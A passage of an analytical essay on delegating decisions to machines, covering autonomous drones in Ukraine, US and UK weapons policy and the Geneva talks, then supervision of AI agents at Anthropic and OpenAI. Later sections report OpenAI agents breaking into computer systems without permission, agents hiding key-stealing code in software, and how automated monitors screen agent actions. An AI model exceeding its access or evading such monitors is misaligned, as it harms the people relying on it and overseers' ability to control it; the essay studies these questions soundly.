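The pilot has chosen the target, so this is the torpedo case from van Diggelen and colleagues' naval examples. But if he sees in the fading picture that the truck is an ambulance, he may no longer be able to stop the attack.

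Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about 6.7 drones per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it. A simple drone costs about $400, according to The Cipher Brief, so guidance cuts the cost per hit from about $2,700 to $530, before counting the price of the guidance itself. It saves money as long as it adds less than about $1,600 to the price of each drone.

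If the link fails *before* the pilot has found a target, the drone can turn back, attack a fixed point on the map or search for something that looks like a target. It selects a target only if it searches.

Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, is hard to classify because pilots and software both had a role in selecting targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that pilots selected the final groups of targets on their screens. Each drone could also identify and prioritise targets with its own camera, and continue after losing the signal, so it might determine which aircraft in the group it hit.

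### Who says that a drone chose its own target

Several reports describe drones that selected and attacked targets with no pilot involved. Just Security discusses the two earlier cases in the table, and Homeland Security Newswire discusses the two from 2026.

| Drone | Who says or suggests that it acted unaided | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, in a 2021 UN report | Some analysts, because it reportedly attacked convoys and retreating troops without a data link | The manufacturer, STM, disputes it and says a human operator performs precision strikes |
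| Russian V2U, from February 2025 | Ukrainian intelligence | An enemy's description of what the drone can do does not show what it did in a given attack |
| Ten Ukrainian "Terminator" drones, in a report of 10 June 2026 | The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy | A developer has an interest in impressing buyers |
| Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian air-defence commanders | They inferred it from the wreck |

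The wreck in Zaporizhzhia contained an Nvidia computer chip and cameras, but apparently no antenna for communicating with a pilot. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It is weaker evidence that the drone chose its targets, because somebody could have loaded a building's coordinates before launch. The chip and cameras might then have been used only for navigation, by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Investigators would need to know what the software was designed to detect before they could tell which explanation is right.

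Kokhanovskyy said that the ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. If independent investigators confirmed this, it would be a clear case of people handing machines the choice of whom to kill.

It is also unclear how common such attacks are. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented human control, while The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare and says most systems use autonomy for steering or avoiding collisions. Both may be right, since an army may have drones that can select targets but not let them do so. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise targets and carry out a whole mission. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an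 operator still made the final decision to attack, according to Just Security.

### Jamming, missing soldiers or better software

Jamming best explains why drones guide themselves in the last seconds of an attack. When the link fails, the pilot can no longer steer, and without onboard guidance the drone is wasted. Even a tracker that hit only 40% of the time would be far better than none. Ukraine would probably have accepted a much cruder program than the one it has, so greater machine intelligence made the handover possible but did little to cause it.

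Jamming does not force an army to let drones choose their targets, though. Since 2024 both sides, which face the heaviest jamming in the world, have flown large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable as thin as fishing line. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and no transmitter can jam it. But it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so fibre does not suit every attack.

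Ukraine has a severe shortage of soldiers. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and The Cipher Brief puts front-line units at 50–60% of their authorised strength. One brigade reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone pilots in a week.

So far, the shortage has mainly moved people away from the front, but they still make the decisions. Fedorov's near-term goal is for pilots to control drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025 armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, but people controlled them remotely and reloaded them every 48 hours. Remote control saves lives, but it doesn't greatly reduce the number of operators needed, because each machine still needs someone's attention. Fewer operators are needed when one pilot supervises a dozen drones that find their own targets. Fedorov's long-term aim is full autonomy.

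Better AI mainly affects which targets a drone can find. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could already search for enemy radars and destroy them unaided. Radars emit a strong, distinctive signal, so the Harpy did not need to interpret images. A soldier in a wood is much harder to recognise and to tell apart from a farmer. Cheap chips that can run image-recognition programs have therefore widened the range of attacks that an army could hand over to machines. Whether an army hands them over still depends on how much it wants to save pilots and how concerned it is about killing the wrong people.

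### What American rules allow

The US defence department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires reviews before commanders may use most autonomous weapons, and it requires that the weapons be designed to allow the "appropriate levels of human judgment" discussed earlier. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

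On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no revised version seems to have appeared by the start of December.

In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved new targeting guidance that hints at where policy is going. According to NDTV, the guidance contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. The guidance adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, which is almost word for word the argument from competition. It also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible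 for their priorities and for obeying the law of war.

Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This describes practice, but the directive would not require a human in the loop for those decisions. The Pentagon can also decide which decisions count as "critical".

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance closely. Congress's auditors, the GAO, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects and reported in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) explains that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements did not match those principles, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the system continuously once it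 was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. Even so, the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and a military that is serious about supervising these systems should be able to fill the rest.

In September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command will not exist for about a year. By December its planners had near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

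### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier has also tried to limit what the Pentagon may delegate. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company went to court.

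The president sided with the Pentagon in a June memorandum. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had already put Claude in charge of a weapon. The dispute was over which people may set the limits, those at a private company or those in government. Anthropic's argument that models are unreliable should lose its force once they are good enough, as the claim about machine intelligence predicts. Its other argument, that people ought to make the final decision in any case, would still apply however good the models became.

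### Britain's review and the Geneva talks

Britain may also relax its rules, though it has not announced a decision. Semafor, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". As in the American guidance, the reason given is how a rival is expected to behave, not that machines choose targets better.

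An agreement among rivals could in principle remove that pressure. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

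According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should have legal force, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

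Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea. Any single member can block a decision in the talks. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing them but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting.

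Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It is short of soldiers, faces constant jamming and is fighting a larger enemy, so it has stronger reasons than almost any other country to want no limits on drones. Its position suggests that even a government under such pressure may prefer common limits to an arms race, although Ukraine gave up nothing by supporting a protocol that Russia was sure to block.

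Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. The rules would be stricter, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't sign. An army that fears its rival's drones gains little from a treaty its rival has not signed. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because a software change may be enough to let a drone attack without human approval.

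### Commanders and individual attacks

According to Global Issues, Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that AI was crowding out human decisions. He argued that it shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, and lets forces attack unprecedented numbers of targets each day.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people can remain in charge without controlling each action. They compare the machine to a subordinate under mission command, whose commander sets the goal, the rules and an acceptable level of risk, and watches how the operation develops. In their view, insisting on human control of every step assumes that the machine can do little by itself, and wastes the abilities of one that can do more.

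The comparison works only if the machine understands the order as a good subordinate would. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A lieutenant could consider why the commander wanted them destroyed, and might spare a lone tank parked beside a clinic. The swarm can do so only if its software can make that judgement or someone has written a suitable rule beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

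Geiss mostly discusses different decisions from Hepworth and colleagues. Political leaders decided to attack Iran, and senior officers set the limits on civilian deaths in Gaza. Nobody has produced evidence that a program made either choice. Programs now do much of the searching for targets and some of the ranking, and many drones complete an attack without their pilots. In the American and Israeli systems, officers still formally approve each target. Whether they also keep effective control depends on how long they review each target and how often they reject one, and neither military has published those figures.

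## AI agents in companies, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the American and Israeli militaries, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures on how closely people supervise their AI agents. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### From a score to a finished job

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Unlike a lender's scoring program, which turns one application into one number, an agent gets a goal and works out the steps itself. A language model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step.

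Suppose an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice, and an engineer tells an agent to fix it. The agent might work like this:

1. It searches the shop's code for every place that calculates tax.
2. It writes a small test that reproduces the double charge.
3. It changes the code and runs the test again.
4. If the test still fails, it reads the error message and tries something else.
5. When the test passes, it submits the change with a summary.

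The agent may make fifty small choices that no written rule covers, such as which file to edit. But a person chose the aim and can still refuse the result. A company can keep both of those decisions while handing over nearly all the work, but keeping them does not guarantee much control. The agent might fix the double charge by dropping the tax from some orders, and an engineer who only glances at the summary would accept it.

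AI systems have improved quickly at work where someone else sets the goal. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure fifteen months later.

### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user to approve each action. If the user switches to automatic approval, the agent continues until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. Switching moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, as it does between Patriot's two firing modes, except that a programmer can usually undo a mistake.

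Anthropic measured how people use the two settings as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The approval figures compare users who had fewer than 50 sessions with those who had about 750.

Complacency alone should have led experienced users to interrupt less, but they interrupted more. Anthropic concludes that they have changed how they supervise, and now watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals, because a user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. And people who distrusted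 the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not count the mistakes that users missed.

Requiring users to approve every action is not necessarily safer either. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports second-hand that users approve 93% of agents' requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests carelessly, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% if only one request in a thousand were harmful.

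The agent also hands some decisions back to the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of its stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval. The user makes these decisions, but Claude Code chooses which ones to raise. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

### Longer runs between model releases

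Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lengthened from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This figure rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release, which suggests that better models were not the only reason people gave the agent more freedom. Anthropic says users may also have come to trust the agent, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the rest of the product. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

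So people seem to grant a machine authority partly as they learn what it can do, which may be well after it gains the ability. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 also deferred more to a good adviser when they could see that it was good.

Anthropic goes further and describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent may do five hours of human work in forty minutes, so it could complete these long tasks in short runs. Anthropic admits that the time a person needs for a task and the time an agent runs are not directly comparable. Anthropic also earns more money when people use its models more.

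Data from Anthropic's own staff allow a more direct comparison. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The "more likely" version of the claim predicts this pattern. However, an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even from someone who watches it just as closely, so the drop doesn't establish that people gave up any control.

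### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all the increase came in five months.

The word "leads" comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation. It runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the levels that matter here are:

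- **AL3, "collaborates".** The AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** The AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous.** The AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. An engineer who asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, and then checks its answer, might be supervising work at AL4. Claude leads the investigation, but it does not decide that the slow run matters more than other problems.

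The rise may look more sudden than it was. If Claude needed a little less direction each month, many tasks could cross from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the contribution of models much like themselves.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw confidential Anthropic data and interviewed the company's staff between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, some employees thought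 the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, which suggests that self-reports are a poor measure of such gains.

METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because Claude may lead many routine tasks but few important ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

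Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

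### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

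OpenAI sorted the agents' output using another Epoch AI scheme, which divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August the output grew in every category, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. This is evidence about the division of labour in a company with strong reasons to automate and almost unlimited access to good models for its researchers.

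By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also includes time agents spend on bad ideas.

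Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not give the share for failed tasks, so it is unclear how often more help would have made them succeed.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because researchers increasingly take such problems to an agent. This saves everyone time, but the people who ran the sessions now get less practice, and lack of practice is how Bainbridge's control-room operators lost the ability to take over. In a study of its own employees, Anthropic has also raised the question of how to maintain technical expertise.

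### When people cannot review fast enough

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote most of the code that went into its products. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

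Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to 48 minutes, the whole job takes 2.8 hours instead of ten, and review takes up 71% of that time. An even faster agent can save at most another 48 minutes. To save much more, the company has to review less or hand the review to a machine too. Faster coding therefore gives the company a reason to delegate review decisions as well, whether or not machines have become good at reviewing.

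Anthropic has automated another form of supervision. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitoring program screened every action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked the action in about one in 47,000 of them, or somewhat over 20,000 times. At ten seconds per decision, the same work would have needed around 17,000 full-time employees.

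A second program examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of the most serious, though the staff who assigned the tasks could also inspect the results. In most cases, a program now decides whether an agent's action is safe enough to go ahead. The low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the monitor detects dangerous actions.

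### Businesses that buy the technology

Because AI companies' employees and their work are unusual, Anthropic's study also covered how outside customers use Claude. It sampled nearly a million actions from agents that thousands of customers had built. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

About 80% of the actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% figure may also miss some human involvement, because Anthropic cannot see whether the customer's staff review the work later.

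Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy:

| What the agent did | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked that a computer system was running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Installed bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
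| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

In these examples, businesses gave agents less freedom when a mistake could do more harm, which largely fits the delegation model. However, Anthropic picked the examples because they were extreme, so they do not prove a general rule. Anthropic also found an exception that scored high on both freedom and potential harm, in which agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software. It believes many such cases were security tests.

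Complexity had a different effect from risk. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). It is impractical for people to approve each step when there are thousands, so longer tasks may get less supervision even if nobody has decided to trust the agent more.

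None of these figures shows who in an ordinary firm may choose an agent's goals or who must accept its results. A manager might give these responsibilities to the engineer who starts the agent or to a separate department, and the number of approvals could be the same either way.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules requiring that people be able to monitor an agent and intervene. The experiments on automation bias give its argument some support, since people told to verify a computer's instructions still obeyed many wrong ones. But supervisors would still need to notice a problem in time to intervene, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from a rule that lets its agents run for longer.

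### Taking permissions away

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had broken into computer systems without permission. On 20 July it shut down the service its agents used during training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls, while the rest stayed on hold.

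On 7 August OpenAI further restricted its new model Astra, letting researchers run it only in more secure environments, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities.

In earlier cases, companies let many expert systems lapse because users resisted them or a key programmer left, and the US Army's Patriot crews lost the freedom to fire without permission after they had shot down two friendly aircraft. OpenAI, by contrast, restricted Astra partly because the model might be too good at something. Under the delegation model, greater intelligence can be a reason to give a machine less authority, because a more capable machine may make fewer errors but do more damage with each one. If the error rate halves and the average loss triples, the expected loss rises by half.

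OpenAI's removal of permissions from models of Astra's class did not reduce the total amount of training much. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that went to those models in the affected kind of work fell by 59%. Researchers still had reasons to use the idle machines and moved other models onto them, which made up about 85% of the difference. Those percentages imply that the total fell by about 2%.

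Dixon's simulations of organisations suggest when such flexibility helps. When the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, the best of six policies kept adjusting the AI's authority to the evidence. When the AI stayed poor, it was better to fall back quickly on the organisation's own validated procedure. This result assumes that the old procedure still works, which may not be true at a company whose engineers seldom write code themselves.

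Both companies also promised to let outsiders see more. OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, starting with six. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own employees have. These evaluators could find out whether a supervisor really examines the work that Claude leads, which the published index does not measure.

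The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who is ahead. It wants a system that would let companies in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. OpenAI paused some of its training on its own for two weeks, so competition did not make that impossible, but the pause was too short to show whether a company could keep it up while its rivals carried on.
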